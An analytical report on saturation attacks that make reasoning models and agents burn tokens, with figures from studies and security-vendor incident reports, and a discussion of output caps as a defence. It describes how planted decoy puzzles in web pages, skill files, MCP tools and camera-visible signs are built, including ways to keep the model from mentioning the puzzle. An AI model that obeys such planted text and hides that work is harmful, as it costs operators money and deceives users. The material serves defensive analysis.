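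Better abstention would therefore shorten the reasoning on an ill-posed question but not on a hard puzzle. A model that said a valid Sudoku had no solution would be wrong. It could decline the puzzle as too much work, or it could use a program, since a conventional solver needs less than a minute for a puzzle that takes a language model twenty minutes. If the model has a code tool, working through the puzzle by hand is a poor choice of method, even if every step is sound.

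Valid problems can also cause overthinking. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured this in six open models on ordinary benchmark questions. The researchers generated 16 traces for each question and interrupted each trace every 256 tokens to ask for an answer. By their measure, between 41 and 74 percent of the reasoning was redundant, depending on the model. A long trace on a hard problem can therefore include both necessary and redundant reasoning.

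Interrupting the puzzle traces in the same way would show how much of the reasoning was necessary. If the correct solution appeared only near the end, the models needed most of those tokens. If it appeared after 30,000 tokens and the model then spent another 40,000 checking it, much of the trace was overthinking. Yang and colleagues did not run this test or report how often the models solved the puzzles, so their results show how long the reasoning was but not whether it was useful.

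Whether a valid puzzle deserves this much work also depends on who sends it and to which service, which the puzzle's text does not show. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to classify 60 of their prompts, and it labeled 50 as normal, including all 30 Sudoku puzzles. But the instructions listed puzzles among the examples of normal requests, so this result is weak evidence of how well a filter written for a particular service would detect the attack.

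### The newest models

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a saturation test on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. Nobody seems to have repeated Fan and colleagues' experiment on these models either, so it is unknown whether they also write more when a premise is missing.

Anyone running such a test would need to account for the model's settings, which can lengthen its output more than most attacks do, even on ordinary tasks. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests scientific judgment on simulated research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote about 3,500 tokens per task at its default setting and a median of 47,000 to 76,000 at its two highest, or 13 to 22 times as many. The extra reasoning improved its results to the level that GPT-6 Astra reached by default with 3,300 tokens.

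Models generate very different numbers of tokens even at effort settings with the same name. *The Endless Exam* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort on 69 mathematics evaluations. Astra generated 445,123 output tokens and Opus at least 1,702,589, nearly four times as many. So a hostile prompt that drew four times as many tokens from Opus as from Astra would not, by itself, show that Opus was more vulnerable.

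Researchers have tested recent models on faulty questions, but mainly to see how they reply. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) paired consistent engineering problems with contradictory versions. GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 impossible versions and Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7, although the two models solved similar numbers of ordinary problems. When the newer Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 failed to reject an impossible problem, they almost always stated the contradiction and then solved a repaired version. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 in the first round of tests but not in a second, so the improvement may not be real.

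BullshitBench, described on Arena's model-comparison site, tested more than 80 models, many at several reasoning levels, on 100 nonsense questions. Three models judged whether each reply challenged the question. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models did much better than any other company's, though one of the judges was also a Claude model, Sonnet 4.6. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from all companies accepted such questions at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025, whereas the later Claude models objected to more than 70 percent. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar mathematics test on the MathArena platform, which asks models to prove false statements and gives full marks to those that point out the error.

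These grades suggest that some models have become better at rejecting a faulty question, which a model must do to stop early. But the grades don't depend on response length, so a model can earn full marks in any of these tests whether it uses 300 tokens or 30,000.

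## Can text from a third party saturate a system?

Many applications search the web or open files before they answer, and the model reads what they find along with the user's question. An attacker who controls one of those sources can add a puzzle that takes a lot of reasoning to solve, without sending anything to the system directly. When a user later asks an ordinary question, the model works on the puzzle as well, and the operator or the user pays for the extra reasoning. In experiments, planted text has made models write up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens.

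Planting text in a web page lets an attacker avoid the account requirement and rate limits that apply to typing prompts into a chatbot, because each request comes from a different, innocent user. At $20 per million output tokens, a planted puzzle that adds 7,000 tokens to an answer costs the operator an extra 14 cents. If an application retrieved the page 100,000 times, the operator would pay an extra $14,000, while the attacker would pay nothing after publishing it.

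### A puzzle in a retrieved page

Kumar and colleagues call the planted puzzle a decoy, and they look for decoys with many small steps that the model can check. Besides Sudoku, they used Markov decision processes, planning problems in which the solver works out the long-run reward of each possible situation by repeated arithmetic. The three models they tried first used an average of 14,932 reasoning tokens on these planning problems.

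To make the decoy more demanding, the researchers then have a language model read a few earlier decoys with their scores and write new ones. They test each new decoy several times with a dummy question and average the logarithms of the token counts, because the count for the same decoy can vary widely between runs.

The hardest part is keeping the puzzle out of the answer, because a model normally reports a solution it has found, and that would alert the user. If the planted text only tells the model to solve the puzzle silently, the model tends to ignore it, since the solution has no use. Kumar and colleagues therefore made the model use the result for a small task, such as deciding whether to include a certain harmless word in the answer. In one failed attempt, the model wrote in its trace that the task seemed inappropriate. In a successful one, it did the arithmetic, added the word and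 never mentioned the puzzle. The user gets a correct answer, perhaps with one odd word in it, after a longer wait.

The researchers put the decoys directly into the text supplied with each question. Their results therefore assume that the application has already retrieved the attacker's page, which an attacker would have to arrange in practice.

### The 46-fold increase

The largest test covered nine models and used a simple decoy that the search had not improved. The questions came from three collections. FreshQA contains factual questions with long Wikipedia articles, SQuAD has easy questions about short Wikipedia passages, and MuSR has long stories that require deduction, including murder mysteries. These are the average numbers of reasoning tokens for six of the models:

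| Model | SQuAD, normal | SQuAD, decoy | Length ratio | Mysteries, normal | Mysteries, decoy | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 160 | 7,440 | 46 | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 160 | 6,120 | 39 | 1,180 | 5,680 | 5 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 140 | 4,900 | 35 | 650 | 4,920 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 2,940 | 20 | 1,030 | 5,770 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 | 140 | 2,870 | 20 | 670 | 1,810 | 3 |
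| DeepSeek-R1 | 220 | 4,450 | 20 | 380 | 710 | 2 |

The ratio of 46 comes from o1, one of the models in the first version of the paper, from February 2025. It depends as much on how little o1 normally writes for easy questions as on the decoy. With the decoy, o1 wrote between 7,150 and 7,710 tokens on every set of questions, while its normal length ranged from 160 to 1,300. The number of added tokens, about 7,300 on SQuAD and 6,400 on the mysteries, gives an operator a better estimate of the damage.

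Answers to the SQuAD questions mostly stayed correct, with accuracy falling by no more than two percentage points for any of the six models in the table. On the mysteries, the change in accuracy ranged from a fall of 14 points for Claude 3.7 to a rise of 8 for Gemini 2.5. Each model answered only about 50 mysteries, so some of this is noise, but the decoy may also have distracted the models from the story.

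Lowering o1's effort setting reduced the number of reasoning tokens it used under attack, but the attack still caused a large increase. Token use rose from 350 to 4,940 at low effort and from 810 to 10,180 at high effort.

### Decoys for any page and for one page

An attacker can paste the same general decoy into any number of pages without knowing what they are about or what users will ask. But the decoy is easier to spot because it has nothing to do with the text around it.

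A page-specific decoy takes more work because the attacker must identify the facts most readers will want from the page and make them appear to depend on the puzzle. In an article about travel to Mars, for example, the puzzle was disguised as a landing simulation whose result the model needed. A filter that removes such a puzzle may also remove the facts the answer requires. The extra work makes most sense for a page that a model would consult to answer many people's questions.

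Kumar and colleagues compared the two kinds on 50 FreshQA questions. These are the average numbers of reasoning tokens:

| Decoy | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 560 | 550 |
| General | 3,600 | 3,200 |
| General, improved by search | 11,900 | 6,300 |
| Page-specific | 13,600 | 6,800 |
| Page-specific, improved by search | 15,500 | 12,800 |

An earlier version of the paper gave 7.8 as the highest length ratio for page-specific decoys. In the updated results for GPT-5, the highest is 27.7. The paper's table lists GPT-5's normal length as 640 tokens, but the text and the ratios use 560. With 640, the highest ratio would be 24.2.

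The researchers describe general decoys as the stronger kind, which fits the older maximums of 46 and 7.8. On these two models, though, page-specific decoys drew more tokens and were also more likely to show in the answers. A score for how well the answers kept to the user's question stayed at 100 percent with general decoys, but with the strongest page-specific decoys it fell to 90 percent on GPT-5 and 80 percent on DeepSeek-R1.

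Decoys can work on models they were not designed for. Those optimised on o1 raised DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than the 10.5-fold increase from decoys optimised on DeepSeek-R1 itself. Decoys optimised on o1-mini did much worse on o1, raising its reasoning 2.9-fold. These transfer tests covered only three models, all from 2024 and early 2025.

### Newer models and coding agents

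Kumar and colleagues conclude that models have become more vulnerable over time. With a general decoy, reasoning tokens rose from 2,180 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 3,610 for GPT-5, and from 1,710 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 to about 3,900 for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. But OpenAI's older o1 wrote 7,150 tokens in the same test, about twice as many as GPT-5, so the OpenAI trend depends on which model the comparison starts with. It is safer to conclude that newer models still solve the decoys.

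The most practical of the newer tests involved coding agents. An agent works in repeated steps and can call tools, and a coding agent uses them to read and write the files of a software project. The researchers planted decoys in three places: the project's description (its README file), the code itself, and skill files, which tell an agent how to carry out a certain kind of task. They then asked for small programs such as a blackjack game. Skill files worked best on all three agents:

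| Agent and model | Reasoning, normal | Reasoning, decoy | Output, normal | Output, decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186 | 795 | 2,657 | 9,929 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 225 | 622 | 2,495 | 10,545 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722 | 9,175 | 182 | 389 |

All the finished programs passed their tests, so a user who checked only the result would have found nothing wrong. The largest increase in reasoning length was by a factor of 12.7, on OpenCode. Kumar and colleagues consider Claude Code more robust on average, because decoys in the README file and in the code raised its reasoning by factors of only 1.4 and 1.1. But its output more than doubled in both cases, and output tokens cost as much as reasoning tokens. Agents sometimes wrote extra files to solve the decoy instead of working it out in the reasoning trace. Writing these files still adds to the cost, and the files may reveal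 the attack.

Pictures had a weaker effect. The researchers added irrelevant material, such as facts about cats in Swahili, to 15 images of everyday things and asked simple questions about the images. Reasoning grew by a factor of 2.7 on Kimi K2.6, 2.2 on GPT-5 and 1.5 on Claude Sonnet 5.

### Signs in front of a camera

A robot that uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, can read words in its camera's view. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) tested whether a readable sign could delay such a robot's decisions.

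In the prompt, the developer told the model to act as a driving assistant and describe its decision in one sentence. The signs contained tasks that could not be answered in one sentence. A typical sign combined a calculation about speed, a choice between two people's lives, a request for a short algorithm and an order to explain before deciding.

A genetic algorithm assembled the signs from such parts. To avoid waiting for full responses, the researchers scored each candidate by checking the first 32 tokens of the reply for words that had been common at the start of long replies. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the full delay.

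They placed the four best signs in 3,000 road photographs that the search had not used. They also printed a sign on paper and showed it to the camera of a small robot in an office. The table gives the delay with a sign divided by the delay without one:

| Model | Four signs, 3,000 photographs | Printed sign | Random text | Added delay, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 | 2.25–6.96 | 2.03 | 1.01 | 36.7 seconds |
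| Qwen3-VL | 1.81–3.11 | 2.06 | 1.04 | 69.5 seconds |
| Kimi-VL | 1.15–2.24 | 4.74 | 0.97 | 29.5 seconds |

The nearly sevenfold slowdown is a best case for the attacker, because the researchers optimised the signs on Gemma3 and then tested them on the same model, changing only the photographs. On the two models not used in the optimisation, the strongest sign slowed decisions by a factor of about two to three.

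The delay of "over a minute" in the headline of Help Net Security's *An AI overthinking attack can tie a robot up* is also an extreme. It corresponds to the slowest 5 percent of cases on Qwen3-VL, where signs added at least 69.5 seconds. Most signs in most photographs caused a much shorter delay.

The random text was a paragraph about weekly classes at a community centre. It hardly changed the delay, so having many words on a sign does not by itself explain the effect. A stricter control used a sign with an instruction to reason about the scene step by step. This sign multiplied the delay by 1.32 on Kimi-VL, 1.36 on Qwen3-VL and 3.52 on Gemma3. On the same 100 photographs, an optimised sign multiplied it by 4.54, 3.52 and 16.75 respectively.

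The figure of 16.75 is more than twice the highest ratio for Gemma3 in the main test. The smaller test used different photographs and divided one average delay by another, which may explain the difference. Han and colleagues found that the slowdown varied greatly between scenes.

Conflict between the signs and the scene may have lengthened the reasoning. One published trace repeatedly mentions that the picture does not show the child described on the sign, then returns to what the vehicle should do, which looks like an attempt to reconcile the sign with the scene. But the signs also contained requests for extra work. One of Gemma3's replies began by announcing an analysis, the requested algorithm and an ethical discussion, so the model was largely following the sign's instructions. To separate the two causes, the researchers would need to test signs that contradict the scene but contain no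 requests.

Decoys written for chatbots mostly failed when they were placed on signs. Four decoys from Kumar and colleagues slowed Gemma3 by factors of 2.4 to 3.8 but changed the delay on Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL by at most 12 percent. Four *ThinkTrap* prompts had almost no effect on any of the models. An attacker evidently has to adapt the text to how the system will read it.

The robot stood still during the test, as Help Net Security points out, so the experiment measured delay and not accidents. The models were also slow to begin with. In the published example, a decision took 8.2 seconds with the random text in view and 47.7 seconds with the optimised sign. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 114 metres in 8.2 seconds, so such a model would be too slow for safe emergency braking even without an attack. The threat is more realistic for less urgent decisions, such as planning a route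 or choosing the next task.

### How the cost compounds in an agent

An agent can process a planted text many times, while a chatbot may process it only once. A language model has no memory between calls, so the agent's software usually sends the conversation so far, including earlier tool results, with each new call. A long document that enters the conversation at step 2 is therefore also part of the input at steps 3, 4 and 5, and the provider bills for it each time.

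Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for this. If the first call contains *P* tokens and each tool result adds *T* tokens, then *N* calls process

total input = N × P + T × N(N − 1) / 2

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. Suppose *P* is 2,000 and *T* is 1,000. Five calls process 20,000 input tokens, which cost 8 cents at $4 per million. Forty calls process 860,000, which cost $3.44. Making eight times as many calls therefore raises the input cost 43-fold. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the bill, but the cost still grows in the same way.

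A hostile source can increase an agent's computation by returning more text, making the model write more at each step, or getting the agent to take more steps. Extra steps add the most computation when each one also adds text, because every later call has to process all of it again. None of this requires long reasoning. Much recent work on agents measures repeated reading or needless tool calls, which are closely related to saturation attacks.

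Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested six model families, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, with a malicious tool that returned plausible padding and a suggestion to call a tool again. Among the sessions with a listed price, 69 attacks cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most. Nine harmless sessions cost 1.4 cents on average and 2.5 cents at most. The attacks therefore cost about 59 times as much on average, though nine sessions are a small sample for comparison.

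They also report a maximum "amplification" of 14,293, which is all the input processed in a session divided by the input of the first call. The opening message was only 2 to 10 tokens long, so the denominator could be very small, which makes the dollar figures more useful.

Amplification was higher when the agent kept going for more turns. On Llama 3.3, all nine sessions with the plainest attack ended within two turns, and amplification averaged 22.6. An attack that began with small, normal-looking results and enlarged them later averaged 385.7 on the same model. Across all the models, the correlation between amplification and the number of turns was 0.79.

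To isolate the effect of rereading, the researchers ran the same tasks with full tool results in the history and again with earlier results deleted or compressed. Keeping the full results raised the average cost by 21 to 36 percent. This is far less than the formula might suggest, presumably because the tasks were short and the history was only part of the input. Rereading adds a lot to the cost mainly when something else keeps the agent running.

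### Attacks through tools

The largest increases so far come from malicious tools. Agents often connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets outside companies run servers offering search, databases and other functions. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) turned harmless servers into malicious ones by changing only their descriptions and messages. The altered server required the agent to make several calls, each containing a long, useless list, before it returned the correct result so that the agent could finish the user's task.

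The method gets around the cap on response length, which limits attacks on a single response. The test system capped each response at 16,384 tokens, but six responses can total 98,304. Under attack, the six models averaged between 57,000 and 90,000 output tokens per request, or 66 to 658 times their normal averages of 87 to 1,298. Mistral Large, which normally averaged 87 tokens, had the highest ratio.

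The attack also roughly halved the speed of other users' harmless jobs on the same machine. It filled 35 to 74 percent of the key-value cache, compared with less than 1 percent in most normal runs. The tests ran in a simulator with one tool per task, so a complete commercial system may behave differently.

Zhou and colleagues' claim that the attack preserves task success is only partly true. Without the attack, Llama 3.3 completed 98.1 percent of one set of tasks. Under attack, it both completed the task and produced the long chain of calls in 96.2 percent of runs. For a Llama model trained on DeepSeek's outputs, the corresponding figures on another set were 95.4 and 76.3 percent. Some of that gap may come from runs in which the model completed the task without producing the long chain.

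Their comparison with OverThink helps show whether reasoning compounds. They placed a decoy in the user's question, then repeated it over six tool calls. On Mistral Large, the average rose from 1,453 tokens to 11,704. On Qwen3-32B it rose only from 8,743 to 14,389, and on GLM-4.5-Air it fell slightly, from 12,580 to 11,720. Some models apparently do not solve the decoy again each time it appears, so an operator cannot estimate the total by multiplying the tokens used on one decoy by the number of steps.

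A tool can waste an agent's effort even when its output is true. *OverServe* (2026) pairs a prompt with a tool that accurately reports whether background updates have finished. When nothing was changing, an agent running on a Qwen model checked the status once and made five tool calls in all. When the updates never stopped, it made 40 calls, 36 of them status checks, and reached its limit of 40 turns in every run. A second prompt and tool raised the number of calls from 5 to 42. A check for false or malicious statements would have found nothing, because every status report was accurate. But the attack needs a suitable prompt as well as a tool, so it is harder to carry out than leaving text on a web page.

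Increases were smaller in tests closer to normal use. Zhang, Xia and colleagues cite *Clawdrain*, a study that planted a malicious skill in OpenClaw, an agent that can operate a computer, running on a commercial model. Token use rose six- to sevenfold, and about ninefold in some cases when the agent failed. They also cite a study in which tools referred the agent to one another in a circle, which raised token use up to 142-fold.

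Planted text can also spread between agents. In their survey of resource-consumption threats, Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe *CORBA*, an attack in which one agent passes a self-copying instruction to others, which pass it on in turn. They add that researchers have hardly studied agents' long-term memory. An agent that saved a decoy in its notes might read it again in later sessions, even after the original page had disappeared.

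## Has it happened outside the laboratory?

Criminals run up companies' AI bills, but in the cases security companies have documented, they used stolen credentials and very large numbers of requests. Neither requires an input that provokes long reasoning. When Bitsight described "token torching" in July 2026, it had not seen a confirmed case. In September, another security company, Forcepoint, told SC Media that it had not yet seen a real example of a related attack on agents.

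### Talk of token torching

Bitsight uses "token torching" for any abuse that makes an AI system waste tokens, time and money, including needless tool calls and endless loops. It describes three methods: the "contradiction injection" mentioned earlier, hidden puzzles ("decoy injection"), and prompts that draw long or repetitive responses. Bitsight calls these methods very effective but gives no measurements, and the experiments support that claim much better for decoys than for contradictions. Its post ends by recommending its own products.

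Emma Stevens, who wrote the post, told IT Brew that she had found 275 results on the deep and dark web, which ordinary search engines don't cover. In these, people claimed to have carried out token torching or discussed how to do it and what to use it for. Stevens saw no proof of the claims, so the number is a rough measure of interest rather than actual attacks. A later Bitsight post again mentioned attackers discussing the idea, this time as a way to distract a victim.

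Forcepoint's own evidence is a simulation. The company gave a research agent a poisoned source that kept suggesting further topics, and the agent made 500 tool calls at a cost of $10. The simulation shows how a source can keep an agent busy, but not what a real attack would cost, because Forcepoint chose both the 500-call limit and the price of two cents per call.

### Stolen access and large bills

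Better evidence of real attacks comes from the security company CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which covers July 2025 to June 2026. CrowdStrike classified the attacks it saw using ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques against AI systems maintained by the non-profit MITRE. "Impact" techniques, which disrupt or damage a system, made up 8 percent of the ATLAS techniques CrowdStrike observed. "Cost harvesting" was the most common of these, so it made up at most 8 percent of the total. The data are proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the figures.

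MITRE defines *Cost Harvesting* as deliberately overloading a victim's AI services to make them more expensive. Attackers can send a flood of ordinary requests, send fewer but more demanding ones, or manipulate an agent into making wasteful tool calls. Saturation attacks use demanding requests, and MITRE's *Resource-Intensive Queries* explicitly includes prompts that require complex reasoning. But CrowdStrike's figure covers *Cost Harvesting* as a whole, so it does not show whether any of the attacks used such prompts.

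The one case it describes in detail did not depend on ambiguous or conflicting inputs. In May 2026, somebody obtained a long-term access key to a company's cloud account and tried to use the AI models available through it. The cloud service refused at first, partly because nobody had filled in a required form about the intended use. The intruder created temporary credentials with full administrator rights, submitted the form and began sending requests. Nearly 200,000 arrived in the first two minutes, before the service began to throttle them.

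That is about 100,000 requests a minute, or ten thousand times the rate at which Li and colleagues exhausted the memory of their small test server. The requests varied in length and went to many different models, so CrowdStrike concluded that most of them probably came from the intruder's own customers. Shivam points out in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* that CrowdStrike does not say what the incident cost. If every request had succeeded and cost two cents, like the normal question in the earlier example, the first two minutes would have cost about $4,000. But many requests produced error messages, and prices differ between models.

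By MITRE's definition, this case looks more like theft than cost harvesting. MITRE separates attacks meant to harm the victim financially from those that use the victim's resources for other purposes. A thief who resells access wants the service to keep running, and the victim's bill is a side effect. CrowdStrike discusses such thefts, which it calls "LLMJacking", as part of the same trend as cost harvesting, so some of the attacks it counted as cost harvesting may also have been thefts.

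Google has reported similar thefts, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. One group used stolen keys to create more keys and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges. Another attacker signed victims up for pay-as-you-go contracts and sent large volumes of requests to expensive models. The attacker kept creating and deleting accounts to get around rate limits, and also checked the victims' billing pages to track the financial damage. These checks suggest that some attackers may want to cause a loss as well as obtain free access.

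In the earlier example, running up a $100,000 bill would take about 5 million normal questions at 2 cents each or 250,000 hostile ones at 40 cents. Someone with a stolen key could therefore use saturation inputs to cause the same loss with far fewer requests. But a reseller has no reason to use them, because needless reasoning uses up capacity that customers would pay for. An attacker who only wants to cause a loss can also choose a more expensive model, which is easier than finding inputs that prolong its reasoning.

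### What the OWASP ranking measures

OWASP (2026), a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of the ten most serious security risks in applications built on language models. "Unbounded consumption" rose from tenth place in the 2025 edition to sixth in the 2026 edition. The category covers applications that don't adequately limit how much computation users can consume. It includes saturation attacks, but also floods of ordinary requests and charges run up with stolen keys.

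Unbounded consumption even includes some attacks whose main aim is neither to run up costs nor to cause disruption. In model extraction, for example, an attacker sends a model many questions, which can be easy and have short answers, and uses the answers to train a copy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists this theft of intellectual property alongside financial loss and disruption as a possible result of unbounded consumption.

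The new edition does put more emphasis on costly reasoning. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by a security vendor, OWASP rewrote the entry around the gap between what a request costs the attacker and what it costs the victim. It says reasoning models, images and connected tools are among the features that widen this gap.

The higher rank mostly reflects opinion, because a vote among practitioners counted for three quarters of the ranking. Data on past incidents, which OWASP used for the first time, counted for the rest. According to ReversingLabs, another vendor, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. The 6,639 with enough detail to classify were spread over all ten categories, and the rank does not show how many involved unbounded consumption, let alone prolonged reasoning.

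Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP argues that companies work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases. This may be true, but one could say the same about a low count for almost any risk that people take seriously.

A rank is also relative. Unbounded consumption now scores higher than four categories that used to rank above it, including improper output handling, which fell from fifth to tenth. This does not show that attacks have become more frequent or more expensive.

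### Who pays for the extra tokens

With per-token billing, the account holder pays for hostile questions, so the attack has to go through somebody else's account. The attacker can use a stolen key, an application that is free or cheap to use, or text planted where an application will read it. Suppose an application's operator charges users five cents a question and pays a provider the prices in the earlier example. The operator earns three cents on a normal question and loses 35 cents on a hostile one. The provider still receives its usual price for every token, unless it agrees to a refund.

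With a flat subscription, the provider bears the cost at first. At the prices in the example, 50 hostile questions would use up a $20 monthly fee, although the provider's own cost per token is presumably lower than its price. A monthly usage limit caps the provider's loss, but it can shift part of that loss to an innocent subscriber. If a planted puzzle uses up half of a subscriber's monthly allowance, the subscriber pays the same fee but has less left for real work.

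On a self-hosted server, an attack mainly takes up capacity. A server that can generate 1,000 tokens per second across all users produces 3.6 million an hour, enough for 3,600 normal questions of 1,000 tokens or 180 hostile ones of 20,000. An attacker who sends 90 hostile questions an hour takes up half of the server. This adds little to the operator's costs apart from electricity. Users have to wait at busy times but may not notice the attack at quiet times.

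Many companies run their own models on rented machines and use software that rents more machines when demand rises. MITRE notes that an attack can trigger this process. Users may then notice little delay, but the operator pays for the extra machines.

### What an attacker could gain

A saturation attack brings no direct profit, because nobody will buy a model's reasoning about a pointless puzzle. Thieves can sell stolen access, and Google describes specialists called "LLM Mixers" who combine stolen accounts and resell their use to subscribers. A saturation attacker could in principle demand money to stop, as some ordinary denial-of-service attackers do. A competitor might also want to make a rival's service slow or unprofitable.

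Stevens suggests that attackers may want to use up a company's resources, cause a nuisance or create a distraction. Security staff investigating what is consuming tokens have less time to notice somebody stealing passwords. Bitsight adds that rising costs could force a company to switch off its AI features.

These aims require different attacks. A distraction works only if the victim notices it, so it needs a sudden and obvious increase in use. An attacker who wants to run up a large bill would do better to keep each day's increase small enough that nobody investigates. Chatter about distraction is therefore weak evidence of how many quiet attacks to expect.

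### Rare or unnoticed?

Saturation attacks are probably rare. They earn no money directly, and criminals who can steal a key have an easier way to cause the same loss. Security vendors also have a commercial interest in publicising a real case, so they would probably report one if they found it. Bitsight looked for proof among people who claimed to have carried out attacks and found none.

But some attacks could easily pass for heavy use. Stevens advises companies to look for users who normally send three to five requests a day and suddenly send 75 in an hour. Five hostile requests a day, each producing twenty times the normal output, would use as many output tokens as 100 normal requests without triggering that alarm. MITRE also warns that a few demanding requests may be harder to detect than a flood.

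A company may also have evidence of an attack that nobody examines. Jyotika Singh, a researcher at Forcepoint, says that security teams rarely watch cloud bills, while finance departments rarely review prompts or the design of agents. CrowdStrike's threat hunters mainly look for signs of intrusion, such as stolen credentials and unusual administrator activity. Somebody who types a hard puzzle into a public chatbot leaves no such signs. Vulnerability databases, which supplied much of OWASP's incident data, can also miss saturation attacks because these attacks don't need a software flaw.

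Small attacks are more likely to go unnoticed than large ones. A service that answers a million questions a month at two cents each spends $20,000. If the planted puzzle from the earlier example reaches 1 percent of those questions and adds 14 cents to the cost of each answer, the monthly bill rises by $1,400, or 7 percent, which could easily look like normal growth. An unexpected bill of $100,000 would almost certainly lead to an investigation, and investigators would probably find the hostile inputs if the company had kept its logs. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore fairly good evidence that large attacks are rare, but weak evidence about small ones.

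Operators could use records that many of them already keep to look for planted decoys. With the number of reasoning tokens for each request and a list of the pages the model read, they could compare similar questions answered with and without a particular page. If answers that used the page regularly took thousands of extra tokens, the page would be worth checking. Malicious prompts typed directly into a chatbot would be harder to identify this way, because an ordinary user's difficult questions can also take many tokens.

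## How well do reasoning budgets contain the damage?

A reasoning budget limits the tokens, time, steps or money that a request, session or user may consume. With a hard cap on output, no single response can consume more than a known amount, whatever the input. But an operator who serves difficult requests has to set the cap high, and many saturation attacks stay below it. Operators also need limits for whole sessions and groups of users, because consumption can add up across many responses even if none reaches its cap.

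### Caps on output

If every response stops at a fixed number of tokens, the most that the output can cost is

worst-case spend = requests × cap × price

At $20 per million output tokens, these are the maximums for 1,000 requests:

| Cap in tokens | Maximum cost |
|---|---|
| 64,000 | $1,280 |
| 25,000 | $500 |
| 8,000 | $160 |
| 1,024 | about $20 |

The bound holds even for attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which no filter can guarantee. It leaves out the cost of input, which is small for short prompts. The formula counts each call to the model as a request, so an agent that makes six calls per question can cost six times as much. Automatic retries also raise the maximum. If an application doubles the cap and retries after each unfinished answer, three attempts that start at 8,000 tokens can use 56,000 in total.

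In OpenAI's API, the max_output_tokens setting is a hard limit of this kind. It covers the reasoning, the visible answer and some hidden formatting. When a response reaches the limit, generation stops and the API marks it "incomplete". This can happen before the model has written any visible text, and the customer still pays for the input and the reasoning.

OpenAI recommends that developers new to its reasoning models reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. Liu and colleagues trained an attacker whose prompts drew an average of 18,759 tokens from ten models, so a cap of 25,000 would leave most of its effect intact. Limits on input length, which OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* recommends, would do even less against this attacker, because its shortest prompts averaged 60 tokens.

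A cap that keeps the bill low may still leave a small server overloaded. Li and colleagues also tried several caps in their small-server test, again with ten hostile prompts a minute. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, the server did almost as badly as with no cap. Only a cap of 128 tokens kept its speed stable. Ten responses a minute require about 21 tokens per second if each has 128 tokens, 43 if each has 256 and 171 if each has 1,024. The server slowed at 256, so it could probably sustain between 21 and 43 tokens per second.

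Li and colleagues conclude that a cap is not a practical defence, because 128 tokens are too few for a useful service. That is true of their server, but a machine that generates 1,000 tokens per second could handle the same ten prompts with a cap of 1,024 and have more than 80 percent of its capacity left.

### What a lower cap cuts off

Lowering the cap from 64,000 to 8,000 tokens reduces the worst-case cost of 1,000 requests from $1,280 to $160, but it also cuts off some legitimate work. The amount depends on the model. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 used about 2,200 tokens on average for AIME competition problems, while DeepSeek-R1 used about 18,100. A cap of 8,000 would probably leave most of GPT-5's answers intact and cut off most of DeepSeek-R1's.

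Averages are only a rough guide to a cap's effect, which depends on how many requests exceed it. Operators can count these requests in their own logs, since OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens with every response. Suppose that 2 percent of a service's normal requests need more than 8,000 tokens. The lower cap then causes 20 failures per 1,000 normal requests, which cost the operator $3.20 in useless output and leave those users without an answer.

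The lower cap also saves at most $1.12 on each hostile request. If there is one hostile request for every 1,000 normal ones, the saving is worth the 20 failures only if each failure does less than 5.6 cents of harm. With 100 hostile requests for every 1,000 normal ones, the break-even point rises to $5.60, so it can make sense to keep a high cap in normal times and lower it during an attack. An operator can also set different budgets for different types of request, if the system can tell them apart before the model starts to reason.

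The user may see a blank reply when a response hits the cap, so the application should check for the "incomplete" status. It should tell the user that the request reached its limit and offer to run a narrower version or try again with a larger budget that counts against the user's own allowance. It should not retry automatically, because a hostile input will use up the larger budget too.

Operators who run their own models can also interrupt the reasoning shortly before the cap, insert the marker that ends the trace, and use the remaining tokens for an answer, with a warning that the model did not finish. This works if the model has already found a solution and is rechecking it. But a half-finished Sudoku is of little use, and a model that has to answer an ill-posed question immediately may invent the missing fact, so the instruction to answer should allow the model to say what is missing.

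### Effort settings

The reasoning-effort setting is much weaker than a cap. OpenAI's guide says the setting "guides the model on how much to think". Its values range from "none" to "max", but not every model supports all of them. GPT-6 Astra, for example, rejects requests that set the effort to "none". At any given setting, the models use more tokens for complex tasks than for simple ones, and saturation attacks exploit this.

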